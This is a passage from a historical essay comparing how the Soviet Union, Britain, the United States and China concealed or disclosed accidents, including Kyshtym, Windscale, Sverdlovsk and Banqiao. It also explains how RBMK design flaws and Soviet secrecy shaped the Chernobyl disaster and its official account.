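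Medvedev was right that stored waste had overheated and exploded, that the wind had spread it over a large area, and that many people left too late. But he dated the accident to 1958, blamed nuclear reactions, and wrote of "hundreds dying". Sir John Hill, the chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, rejected the whole story as "a figment of the imagination", as Patterson (1979) recounts in a review of Medvedev's later book.

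Medvedev answered with evidence from Soviet ecology journals, which had published studies of radioactive lakes, plants and animals that were presented as experiments at unnamed places. He argued that no responsible scientist would deliberately contaminate so large an area, and he used the species in the papers to identify the place as the southern Urals. Soviet scientists had presented some of this research at a 1971 conference in Geneva, in a session that Hill chaired. Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, described driving through the area in 1960 and seeing only the chimneys of destroyed houses. In 1979 a team at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, reviewed more than 150 Soviet papers and agreed that a vast contaminated area existed.

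The Soviet government admitted the explosion on 16 June 1989. The official news agency, Tass, mentioned it in a brief report about a debate in Chelyabinsk over a new nuclear power plant, according to Deseret News' *USSR admits '57 N-blast at weapons plant*. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reports that Tass explained the long silence by saying that the plant was military. Tass gave the right cause and size of release, but said that more than 10,000 people had been "urgently evacuated", when only about a tenth of them were evacuated urgently. Its account of the accident was still substantially true, so the disclosure lag was almost 32 years.

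### Why Western governments kept quiet

The CIA heard about an accident within eight months of its happening. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* describes a CIA message of 23 May 1958 that relayed talk among Soviet staff and visitors at the Brussels world fair. They spoke of an accidental atomic explosion that had killed "several score" people. The American public learned of the message only in 1977, when a citizens' group used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain 14 CIA documents. The agency withheld another 15.

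The Environment & Society Portal argues that the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 and kept quiet to protect the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium plant. The CIA's internal memo *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978) only partly supports this. It advised against publishing an account, partly because the agency might be drawn into the American debate about nuclear power and radioactive waste. But it also called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event", which suggests that the agency's scientists, at least, still had the cause wrong in 1978.

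Other American officials were less sure. In May 1978 a commissioner at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked his staff about the reported accident, and their reply discussed a possible waste explosion. In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, written at the request of the Department of Energy, Soran and Stillman (1982) concluded that careless routine practices, rather than a waste accident, had contaminated the area. They worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and wrote that Medvedev's claims "bear heavily on the whole question of nuclear waste disposal in the US".

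The laboratory's analysts assumed that Mayak had copied Hanford and filled the gaps with guesses, such as an open waste pond that dried out. They were right about the river pollution, and they even considered a chemical explosion of nitrates in the pond. Honest analysts could easily have reached the conclusion that suited the laboratory's sponsor, because Soviet secrecy had hidden the evidence that could have corrected it, so it would be too simple to call this a cover-up.

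### Windscale and the Penney report

Like Mayak, Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Its two reactors supplied a bomb programme that the government wanted to complete quickly. Their cores were blocks of graphite, cooled by air that went up a tall chimney. Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy, and the operators had to heat the core periodically to release that energy safely. The staff knew of the danger because the graphite had heated unexpectedly in 1952. In October 1957, part of the core of one reactor, Pile No. 1, caught fire during one of these planned heatings.

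The main release was on 10 and 11 October. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* puts the release at 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and reaches children mainly through milk. Officials tested milk and banned it within days, and *Airborne Radioiodine* reports that they had about a month's milk from 200 square miles destroyed. Some children still received more than 100 milligray, which for this kind of radiation is comparable to 100 millisieverts. *Airborne Radioiodine* also reports that studies up to 2020 found no statistically significant rise in thyroid cancer among the most exposed groups.

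Sir William Penney, who led the British bomb programme, headed the inquiry into the Windscale fire. The inquiry was internal, since he belonged to the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published a summary in November 1957 that put much of the blame on errors of judgement by the staff. He withheld the full report to protect the alliance with the United States, and the public could not read it until January 1988. The disclosure lag was about a month if the summary counts as a substantially true account, and thirty years if it doesn't. The summary identified the heating of the core as the cause, which favours the shorter figure, but readers could not check what Macmillan had left out.

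### What the regime explains and what military secrecy explains

Windscale and Mayak had much in common. In an essay on Keele University's website, Russell writes that Windscale was under pressure to produce results quickly and that its builders accepted safety risks to save time and money. Russell considers Mayak an especially close comparison. Both states let the organisation responsible investigate itself, and Britain released its full report only seventeen months before the Soviet Union admitted the accident at Mayak. Military secrecy seems to explain these similarities better than regime type does.

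The accidents differed in how soon ordinary people knew about them. A farmer near Windscale learned within days that his milk was unsafe and could read an official explanation within a month, whereas a farmer near Mayak could lose his house without being told why. The political system is a plausible reason, because British newspapers could report the fire and members of parliament could ask about it.

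The contrast is partly physical, however. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a short milk ban removes most of the danger. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, and Mayak's fallout had reached grain, pasture and soil. Britain had a cheap remedy that could work only if the public knew about it, while the Soviet authorities faced the permanent removal of whole villages. This made Windscale the easier accident to be open about, though it doesn't excuse the Soviet authorities for leaving people in place for a year.

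Hanford is a reason not to give democracy too much credit for openness. In December 1949 the plant deliberately released several thousand curies of iodine-131 in a secret military experiment called the Green Run. Nobody told the people downwind, and the government disclosed the release only in 1986, more than 36 years later. The United States could keep the release secret at this remote military site, and it did so for longer than the Soviet Union hid the Kyshtym accident.

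The difference in openness may have affected what engineers could learn from the accidents. Nuclear News' *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) credits the fire with influencing risk assessment, accident modelling and emergency planning. Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, call major accidents a unique source of information for safety standards. For three decades, foreign engineers could not use Kyshtym's lessons about waste tanks. The Soviet state did learn from Kyshtym in private. It set up a research station in the contaminated zone, and Brown says the station's work proved valuable after Chernobyl.

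### Sverdlovsk and Banqiao

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. Boris Yeltsin, who was the region's party chief at the time, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, then led a team that mapped the victims' movements and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. His team documented 66 deaths, but Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, heard from a colleague that there were more than 105.

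On its own, Sverdlovsk is weak evidence about regime type. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and any government breaking it would have had a strong reason to lie. The case is more useful for explaining Western silence over Kyshtym. The United States publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, within a year of the accident, although it was far from certain what had happened. An accident at an illegal weapons laboratory embarrassed only Moscow, whereas the waste tank explosion at Kyshtym also raised questions about the American waste tanks at Hanford.

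The Banqiao dam failure is better evidence that the regime had an effect, because the dam was a civilian structure. It failed in August 1975 after a typhoon brought extreme rain to Henan province, and dozens of other dams failed with it. The hydrologist Chen Xing had objected in the 1950s to the region's dam-building policy and to cuts in the number of floodgates, and officials had removed him from his post. Estimates of the deaths range from about 26,000 in the flood alone to 171,000 including the famine and disease that followed, though some Chinese critics of the dams put the total at 230,000. Chinese specialists published partial accounts from the late 1980s, and Human Rights Watch brought the disaster to wide attention abroad in 1995. The government classified death tolls from natural disasters as secret until 2005.

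Military secrecy cannot explain why a dam accident went undisclosed for twenty to thirty years. The Soviet Union also concealed earlier faults in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, a civilian power station. These are only two civilian examples, but they suggest that one-party states treated ordinary industry with the kind of secrecy that Britain and the United States kept mostly for weapons.

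| Case | Earlier warning | Who knew of it | Who investigated | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym | No clear record of one about the tank | Uncertain | The ministry that ran the plant | 32 years |
| Windscale | Unexpected heating of the graphite in 1952 | Staff at the plant | A board from the Atomic Energy Authority | 1 month for a summary, 30 years for the full report |
| Sverdlovsk | None established | Uncertain | Soviet officials in secret; Meselson's team after 1992 | 13 years |
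| Banqiao | Chen Xing's objections in the 1950s | Officials who overruled him | The water ministry | 20 years for a detailed account abroad, 30 for official release |

### Secrets that have not come out

The table includes only accidents that were eventually disclosed, so its lags make concealment look shorter than it is. Suppose a government hid ten accidents. Five were disclosed after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years, and the other five are still secret after 50. A historian who knows only about the first five will calculate an average lag of 20 years, when the true average is at least 35.

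States also open their archives for different reasons. Britain released the Penney report under a rule that made most government papers public after thirty years. American law lets citizens demand documents, but it let the CIA withhold more than half of those it found on Kyshtym. Much of the Soviet record came out because the regime was reforming and then collapsed. In China, the party that hid Banqiao still decides what to release. The Soviet Union may therefore look worse than China only because researchers have seen more of its files. Some evidence never reached an archive. The KGB confiscated hospital records in Sverdlovsk, and part of the medical proof survived only because two pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes.

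The accidents that are still secret are probably smaller ones. The Kyshtym accident emptied more than twenty villages and left a contaminated zone that ecologists wrote papers about, so Medvedev could find evidence of it. A fire or leak that did not spread beyond a closed site might have left no such evidence, whether in a Soviet-type state or at a democracy's weapons plant.

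## Reactor design in the Soviet Union and the West

A reactor is harder to hide than a government file, and its design is evidence of what the state that built it was willing to pay for. By the 1970s, Soviet and Western engineers understood much the same reactor physics, so differences between their reactors are some evidence of different priorities. The differences also reflect the age of each design and the factories available to build it.

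### Why the Soviet Union chose the RBMK

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Russian abbreviation for "high-power channel-type reactor". Its core is a cylinder of graphite blocks, 11.8 metres across and 7 metres high, with nearly 1,900 vertical channels running through it. Most channels hold uranium fuel, and the rest hold control rods. Water flows up past the fuel and boils, and the steam drives the turbines. The graphite slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. At full power the reactor produces 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat and 1,000 MW of electricity.

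The RBMK descends from the graphite reactors that made plutonium for Soviet weapons, and it had several advantages. It ran on uranium enriched to only about 2%, whereas Western pressurised-water reactors typically use 3% or more. A machine above the core could change the fuel while the reactor was running. The RBMK also needed no large steel pressure vessel, which very few Soviet factories could make.

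The best source on the choice of reactor for Chernobyl is the 1991 report of a Soviet commission led by the engineer N. A. Shteynberg, which appears in full in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). In 1967 planners compared the RBMK, a gas-cooled reactor and the VVER-1000, a Soviet pressurised-water reactor. The RBMK came out worst on engineering and economic grounds, but its equipment was easier to get. The two ministries in charge approved the gas-cooled design in 1968 and switched to the RBMK nine months later. The government wanted 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977, so factory capacity and time seem to have been scarcer than money.

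### How steam can make the power run away

Reactivity measures how fast a chain reaction is growing. At zero, each generation of neutrons is the same size as the one before, and at +1% it is about 1% larger. Nearly all neutrons appear the instant an atom splits, but a small fraction, called β, come from the decaying fragments seconds later. The IAEA's figures imply that β was about 0.5% in an RBMK with well-used fuel.

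While reactivity stays well below β, the reaction can't grow without the late neutrons, so power rises over many seconds or minutes and control rods can keep up. Above β, the instant neutrons are enough by themselves. Power then multiplies by 2.7 in every interval of roughly

T = Λ / (ρ − β),

where ρ is the reactivity and Λ is the average time between one generation of neutrons and the next. In a large graphite reactor Λ is around a thousandth of a second. If reactivity reaches 2β, then T = 0.001 / 0.005 = 0.2 seconds, and power grows about 150-fold in one second. No mechanical rod can react to that in time.

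When cooling water boils in an RBMK, the chain reaction can speed up. In a pressurised-water reactor, water slows the neutrons, which helps sustain the chain reaction, so losing water weakens it. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons and water mostly absorbs them, so more neutrons remain to sustain the reaction when steam replaces water. The void coefficient measures how steam bubbles, or "voids", change reactivity. When it is positive, more power produces more steam, which raises the power further.

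Losing all the water would have lowered reactivity by about 2β with fresh fuel, but raised it by 4 to 5β once the reactor had settled into routine refuelling. The designers had expected a pipe break to add 2β at first and then shut the reactor down by itself, but calculations in 1980 and 1985 put the final effect at +5β.

The Shteynberg commission traced the high void coefficient to a wish to get as much energy as possible out of each load of fuel. According to Malko's *The Chernobyl Reactor*, experiments in the late 1970s showed that fuel enriched to 2.4%, with about 80 extra neutron absorbers left permanently in the core, would bring the void effect below β. The operators would have had to pay for richer fuel. The Soviet Union had already raised enrichment from 1.8% to 2%, but it did not raise it further until after the accident.

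### The rods and the missing alarm

Operators control the reaction with rods of boron carbide, which absorbs neutrons. Most of the RBMK's rods also had a 4.5-metre length of graphite hanging below the absorber, to keep water out of the channel when the operator withdrew the absorber. Popular accounts call this graphite a tip. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed out the water below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so a shutdown could raise reactivity at the bottom of the core for the first few seconds.

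The rods were also slow. They took 18 seconds to go all the way in, compared with 2 to 4 seconds in other reactor types, according to the Chernobyl power station's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*.

Whether a shutdown worked depended on how many rods were already partly in the core. The operating reactivity margin expresses this as a number of equivalent rods. The Shteynberg commission cites later research on what the shutdown system did at different margins:

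| Margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | A strong fall in reactivity |
| About 15 rods | A fall of less than β in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | A rise in reactivity for the first eight seconds |

Chernobyl's rules required the chief engineer's permission to run the reactor with a reactivity margin below 26 control rods, and a shutdown at 15. But the reactor had no alarm or automatic shutdown for a low margin. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. Operators thought the rule was there to keep power evenly spread across the core. Nobody had told them that at a low margin the emergency shutdown button could speed up the reaction.

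Some of these features came from cuts to an earlier design. The 1965 draft had 68 emergency-only rods, and its absorbers and graphite sections were long enough to cover the whole core. The working design had 21 emergency rods and 5-metre absorbers. Cost may not explain every change, but the designers clearly put output first when they rejected the usual rapid shutdown for most emergencies. They chose a gradual reduction in power instead because RBMKs would supply so much of the local grid.

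### The night of 25–26 April 1986

The accident happened during a test of a safety feature. If the station lost outside power, its diesel generators would need about a minute to reach full output (Gill 2026, *Nuclear reactor safety*). Engineers wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could run the pumps in the meantime. They should have established this before unit 4 went into service in December 1983. Tests at the station in 1982, 1984 and 1985 had not solved the problem.

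| Time | Heat output | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | 3,200 MW | Operators began to reduce power. The margin was 31 rods. |
| 14:00 | about 1,500 MW | The Kiev grid controller asked for a delay. Operators had disconnected the emergency cooling for the test. |
| 23:10 | about 1,500 MW | The reduction resumed, with a margin of 26 rods. |
| 26 April, 00:05 | 720 MW | Power was close to the planned test level. |
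| 00:28 | 500 MW, then 30 MW | Power collapsed during a change of control system. |
| 01:03–01:07 | 200 MW | Power steadied, and operators started two extra pumps. |
| 01:22:30 | 200 MW | The margin was 8 rods, according to a calculation made after the accident. |
| 01:23:04 | 200 MW | Operators cut off steam to the turbine and the test began. |
| 01:23:40 | about 200 MW | An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. |
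| 01:23:43 | above 530 MW | Alarms registered high and rapidly rising power. |
| 01:23:46–49 | not recorded | Fuel channels burst and the reactor exploded. |

The long delay made the reactor harder to control. Xenon-135, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the core after a cut in power. To recover from the power collapse at 00:28, the operators had to withdraw most of the control rods, which used up the reactivity margin. Running eight pumps at such low power left the water entering the core only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam.

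The emergency button sent the rods down together. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, later wrote in *Nuclear Engineering International* that, by calculation, the rods added about one β of reactivity. He had served a prison sentence for the accident and had a strong motive to blame the design, but the Shteynberg commission also concluded that pressing the button started the accident. Steam then added more reactivity. An extract from David Mosey's book *Reactor Accidents* in the same magazine gives an estimated peak of 140 to 400 times full power, or roughly 2,200 to 6,400 times the starting level of 200 MW. At the rate calculated above for 2β, power would rise that far in less than two seconds. The real rise was less regular because reactivity kept changing.

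The rods may not have been the trigger. Some analysts think that boiling had already begun at the bottom of the core as the pumps slowed, and Malko cites simulations that reproduce the explosion only when they include both effects. The order hardly matters for judging the design, because according to the IAEA, other events, such as a failed pump or a burst fuel channel, could have caused almost the same accident.

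The operators' decisions still contributed. They ran the test at 200 MW although the plan called for at least 700, and they changed the plan on the spot. The IAEA called their critical actions "most ill judged". But no rule forbade running at 200 MW, and pressing the shutdown button was the normal way to stop the reactor. Dyatlov thought that the reactor would have exploded even if they had cancelled the test and pressed the button earlier.

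### The warnings of 1975 and 1983

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed at Leningrad unit 1, the first RBMK, and radioactive material escaped. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, but in May 1976 a commission set up by the ministry that had developed the reactor called for more work on the void effect and on whether the shutdown system was adequate. The Kurchatov Institute, the scientific supervisor of the design, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. The ministry did not act on this and, according to the Shteynberg commission, did not tell operators of other RBMKs the real cause of the accident. Dyatlov says that the limits of 26 and 15 rods date from this accident, so operators were given the limits without the main reason for them.

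Engineers detected the rod fault at the end of 1983, while starting up Ignalina unit 1, in Lithuania, and Chernobyl unit 4. The Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous. The chief designer told all the RBMK plants that he would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but he never imposed the limit. It might not have helped much, because it would have allowed 150 rods to be fully withdrawn, which could leave a margin of 3 to 5 rods, far below the existing minimum of 15.

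Accounts differ on who knew about this warning. Mosey writes that nobody told the operating community. Chernobyl NPP says that the managers of every RBMK plant knew, and Malko says that operators had a name for the effect, the "end-rods effect". These accounts are compatible if people at the plants had heard of the effect but didn't know when it became dangerous. The operating instructions did not mention it. The IAEA found a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

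| Warning | Earlier sign | Who knew | Who investigated | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad unit 1, 1975 | None established | The ministry and the design institutes | The ministry that developed the reactor | About 15 years |
| Rod tests, 1983 | The chief designer had proposed a countermeasure in 1977 | The design institutes and, on some accounts, plant managers | The design institutes | About 4 years |

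Less than six weeks after the explosion, the authorities announced the main technical fixes for the reactor, most of which engineers had proposed years before. The people who could have ordered these fixes earlier knew at least the outline of the problem, though the party leadership may not have, so ignorance alone can't explain the failure to act. That failure is better evidence of weak incentives inside the ministry than of how Soviet leaders would have responded to a clear warning.

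Soviet regulators were in no position to make the RBMK's designers follow safety rules. Rules from the early 1970s already required a fast shutdown system and warning signals, and Chernobyl's unit 4 did not meet them. The designers were also required to list these breaches but never did, and the regulators approved the safety report in 1975. Until 1984, one of the regulators, the committee for nuclear power safety, belonged to the ministry that had developed the RBMK and had also run Mayak. Chernobyl was a civilian power station, but its design came from an organisation used to military secrecy, so it is a less clear example of civilian secrecy than Banqiao.

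Organizations in democracies also ignore warning signs. Mosey compares Chernobyl with the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 188 people. Unlike the Chernobyl operators, the ferry captains knew what the danger was. They had reported it in writing and in 1985 had proposed indicator lights on the bridge, but the company did nothing.

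### What surrounded the core

A Western pressurised-water reactor normally stands inside a containment, a sealed building of steel and concrete strong enough to hold the steam from a major pipe break. The containment is designed to keep radioactive material in even if everything inside it fails. At Three Mile Island, such a building separated the partly melted core from the public.

The RBMK's designers planned for particular failures. They put sections of the reactor and its cooling circuit in separate strong compartments, with pipes leading to pools of water that would condense escaping steam. The space around the core could withstand two of the 1,661 fuel channels bursting at once. If more burst, the pressure could lift the 2,000-tonne cover, tear the remaining channels and jam the control rods, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986.

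Some pipes were outside the sealed compartments. If one of them broke, deflecting plates would direct radioactive steam into the open air. The designers justified this by estimating that a child nearby would receive a thyroid dose of only 21 millisieverts. That estimate was for a broken pipe and did not account for a possible rupture of the core.

Fully enclosing an RBMK would have been expensive because the building would have had to cover a very large core and the refuelling machine above it. A full containment might not have helped at Chernobyl, and the Shteynberg commission found no serious research on the question. Malko argues that a nuclear explosion equivalent to about 200 tonnes of TNT may have followed the steam explosion, and that no existing containment could have withstood it, though he concedes that this is hypothetical. The lack of a full containment is therefore better evidence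 of the risks the designers accepted than of how many lives one would have saved.

### Cases that do not fit

The Soviet Union built the VVER-1000 with a containment, so it was willing to pay for one in at least some reactors. The first VVER-1000 started up in 1980, while the Soviet Union was still building Chernobyl unit 4, an RBMK, without a containment. Both reactors were built under the same leaders, ministries and censors, so the political system cannot explain the difference between them. The age of the designs explains it better. The RBMK's basic design was from the 1960s, and the Soviet Union kept building it with few changes.

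Finland gives more support to the explanation based on political regime. It bought two smaller Soviet pressurised-water reactors for its Loviisa plant, which opened between 1977 and 1980, and had them built inside steel containments with stores of ice to condense escaping steam. The Soviet Union's allies in eastern Europe ran similar reactors without full containment. Private ownership can't explain Finland's choice, because the buyer was a state company. But Finland could buy Western equipment more freely than the allies could, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of democracy.

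Until Sizewell B opened in 1995, all of Britain's commercial nuclear power stations were gas-cooled and had no American-style containment building. British engineers argued that carbon dioxide gas can't boil, so a leak does not release a burst of steam, and that the graphite core heats up slowly. The later stations also enclosed the core and boilers in a thick concrete pressure vessel. The engineers' argument may well be sound, but the British case goes against the simple thesis that voters and a free press made full containment a condition of building a reactor.

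Canada's CANDU reactors are the most useful comparison with the RBMK because they also have a positive void coefficient. They are cooled and moderated by heavy water, and boiling in the fuel channels raises reactivity. To manage this risk, the standard design has containment and two independent shutdown systems. One drops rods into the core and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid, and either can stop the reaction within a couple of seconds. Engineers could therefore manage a positive void coefficient if someone paid for the protection. The Kurchatov Institute had asked for a faster shutdown system in 1976, but the RBMK got one only after the Chernobyl accident.

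These comparisons suggest that regime type poorly predicts which reactor a country chose, but predicts somewhat better how it handled faults its engineers had found. Soviet engineers could identify the RBMK's faults, but they had no independent regulator, court or newspaper to turn to when the ministry did nothing.

### The RBMK after Chernobyl

The Soviet Union kept its other RBMKs running and modified them. The IAEA relied on Soviet information for most of the changes:

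| Feature | Before the accident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel enrichment | 2% | 2.4% |
| Extra absorbers in the core | 1 at Chernobyl unit 4 | 80 to 90 |
| Usual operating margin | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods |
| Time to insert the ordinary rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | None | More than 2β removed in under 2.5 seconds |
| Minimum power for steady running | None | 700 MW |

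New control rods eliminated the column of water below the graphite. The designers calculated that the fast shutdown system was strong enough to outweigh the reactivity from losing all the coolant. The IAEA warned that the richer fuel would reduce the void effect only if operators did not leave it in the reactor longer to save money.

Lederman reported in *Nuclear Safety Aspects* in 1996 that all RBMKs had received the first round of upgrades by 1991, but that there was not enough money for a second round. The oldest units still needed better emergency cooling and partial containment. Western experts doubted whether some of that work was practical or worth the cost.

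Fifteen RBMKs were running in April 1986. Ukraine closed its last one, at Chernobyl, in 2000, and Lithuania closed Ignalina's second reactor in 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union. Russia was still running seven at the start of 2025. None of them had full containment, and Russia was replacing them with pressurised-water reactors that did.

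## How the Soviet account of Chernobyl was written and overturned

Soviet engineers began work on the RBMK reactor's faulty control rods within weeks of the Chernobyl explosion, while their government publicly blamed the operators. A Soviet commission did not fully describe the design's role until about five years later. The party leadership's private discussions took even longer to become public. According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*, Rudolf Pikhoia, a former head of Russia's state archives, published some of the secret records in 2000. These records allow a comparison between what Soviet leaders were told and what they disclosed.

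### Reports, evacuation and the first announcement

The first reports to Kyiv and Moscow badly understated the accident. The radiation meters still working at the plant could not read above 1,000 microroentgens an hour, and on 26 April the KGB, the Soviet security service, reported that figure as the level at the site. *Political Fallout* (Geist 2014) puts the true level at about 10,000 times that. This error could have occurred without anyone lying, but anyone who knew the meters had reached their limit should have suspected a much higher level.

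Two days later the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was still confused about what had happened. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986) records that the party secretary Vladimir Dolgikh told his colleagues the staff had followed regulations and hydrogen had probably exploded. He reported 130 cases of radiation poisoning and a cloud that had spread 60 kilometres. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said the cloud had already reached Vilnius, almost 500 kilometres away.

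Buses evacuated Pripyat, the plant workers' town of 45,000 people, on the afternoon of 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion. Civil defence officers had protested against the delay. Geist cites a 1989 book for party propagandists that omitted these protests and claimed that radiation in the town had not required an evacuation on the first day.

On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden. That evening Soviet television read a statement of a few sentences admitting an accident. The Politburo had discussed an announcement that day. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, wanted one quickly. Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause panic, and Anatoly Dobrynin pointed out that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway. Nobody mentions Sweden in the record of the discussion, so the record does not show whether the leaders would have announced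 the accident that evening without the Swedish alarm.

Radiation in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres south of the plant, began to rise sharply on 30 April. The authorities still held the May Day parade there the next morning. Valentina Shevchenko, who then headed the presidium of Ukraine's legislature, said in 2011 that Moscow had insisted on it, but Geist notes that she has contradicted herself. A party circular of 8 May, which carried an instruction to destroy it after reading, assured propagandists that people were getting prompt and full information.

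Silence was most harmful in these weeks because radioactive iodine in milk decays quickly. Shlyakhter and Wilson (1992), in *Chernobyl: the inevitable results of secrecy*, report that in early May private citizens in south-eastern Belarus appealed to children not to drink milk, and that officials stopped them for fear of panic. Contaminated food remained on sale for years. Government officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1992) said that between 1986 and 1989, 47,500 tons of meat and 2 million tons of milk with contamination above the legal limits left the region to be mixed with clean produce and sold.

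### Why officials did not follow the civil defence plans

The Soviet Union had a large civil defence organisation, built mainly for nuclear war. It had shelters at Chernobyl and first-aid kits with iodine tablets, and one Russian account says it had held exercises at every nuclear power station in the Russian republic. Geist argues that the organisation urged the authorities to warn people and evacuate them. The party and the KGB held back, in his view because they worried more about the threat to their legitimacy than about public health.

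Soviet leaders blamed civil defence instead. The National Security Archive's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (1986) record serious criticism of it three days after the explosion, along with equipment shortages and badly organised decontamination. Some Russian historians also think it had prepared too much for war and too little for accidents. Both explanations could be right, since they cover different failures. Poor preparation would explain the slow decontamination but not the delay at Pripyat, where the evacuation took only an afternoon once ordered. However, Geist relies partly on memoirs, and civil defence officers also had reputations to protect.

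### What the Politburo heard in July

On 3 July 1986 a deputy prime minister, Boris Shcherbina, presented the government commission's findings on the accident. The fullest record is the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986). Shcherbina ranked the staff's mistakes first, but he also listed the reactor's faults. The effect of steam on the chain reaction was twice as strong as the designers had projected, and the control rods could add to the reaction as they began to enter the core. The commission's experts had concluded that the RBMK did not meet modern safety requirements and that foreign inspectors would "ostracize" it. The commission wanted to finish six units already under construction and then build no more stations of this type.

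Other speakers went further. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) records Gennady Shasharin, the deputy energy minister, admitting that he had known the reactor was unreliable, "but you will not find it in the papers". Valery Legasov, a senior scientist at the Kurchatov Institute, said specialists had known of the RBMK's weak spot for fifteen years. Viktor Bryukhanov, the plant's former director, said he had never heard of the 1975 accident at Leningrad and had not known the reason for the 15-rod limit.

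The ministry that had developed the reactor defended it. Efim Slavsky, who had blamed two managers for the 1957 Mayak explosion, was still the minister in 1986, and he again blamed the people on the site. His deputy, Alexander Meshkov, said that the RBMK was safe if operators followed the rules. Gorbachev told Meshkov that he was defending his professional pride.

Gorbachev also asked why the first news of the radioactive cloud had come from Sweden. The head of the weather service replied that Ukraine's government had received a report within hours. The Belarusian party leader said Belarus had received nothing.

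The energy minister, Anatoly Majorets, then said that foreign publications showed other countries had already modelled the accident, and asked whether the Soviet Union should now "present lies to the IAEA". According to Gorbachev's aide Chernyaev, Gorbachev answered that no interest could justify hiding the truth. Gorbachev also told his colleagues not to hurry to publish anything about the meeting.

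### What the government told everyone else

The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Blame Atom Disaster on Negligence* (1986) reported that the Politburo's public statement of 19 July attributed the accident to "gross breaches" of the operating rules by plant workers and announced that the guilty would stand trial. The statement did not explain the rod fault, though the officials who lost their jobs included Meshkov and Ivan Yemelyanov, a deputy director of the institute that had designed the reactor.

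In late August Legasov led a delegation to Vienna, where the IAEA had invited experts from its member states to review the accident. The 382-page Soviet report was extraordinarily open by Soviet standards. It emphasized the operators' negligence, but the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* noted that it also admitted the steam effect and listed repairs to the other RBMKs, including longer control rods. The report did not say that inserting the rods could raise the power.

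The IAEA's safety advisory group, INSAG, had a week to write its own account, the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. INSAG-1 praised the "frank and open" Soviet presentation and adopted most of it, with a warning that the report was unlikely to be correct in every detail.

Members of the delegation had known more than they said. The engineer Nikolai Shteynberg told the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* that the Kurchatov Institute had examined 13 possible causes in May and June 1986 and confirmed only one, the rods acting together with the steam effect. The institute then prepared the Vienna report. Shlyakhter and Wilson add that a delegate removed about six pages on heavy contamination 100 kilometres north-east of the plant, on what Legasov called orders from above. The dissident physicist Andrei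 Sakharov heard Legasov tell the Soviet Academy of Sciences that October that he had not lied in Vienna but had not told the whole truth. The government classified the report at home, so Soviet citizens could not judge it for themselves.

It is still uncertain why the Vienna report left out the control rods. Shteynberg can only suppose that Slavsky's ministry persuaded the government to protect the reputation of the nuclear industry, which generated about half of its electricity with RBMKs. He also describes a sharper break between the Politburo's findings and the Vienna report than the July record supports. Shcherbina's commission had also put the operators first among the causes, and the Vienna report kept that order while omitting the rods, the strongest evidence against it.

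In July 1987 a Soviet court convicted six men from the plant and its local inspectorate, but no designer stood trial. Bryukhanov received ten years, as did the chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, and Fomin's deputy, Anatoly Dyatlov. Geist describes the prosecution as part of an effort to blame the disaster on a few expendable people.

### How the official version came apart

The data released in Vienna helped foreign analysts find what the delegation had left out. Late in 1986 some of them tried to reproduce the explosion from the Soviet figures on rod positions and power. The steam effect alone was too weak to explain the reported surge, so they suggested that the control rods had also added reactivity. Soviet experts admitted that the rods could do this at another Vienna conference in the autumn of 1987, after the trial.

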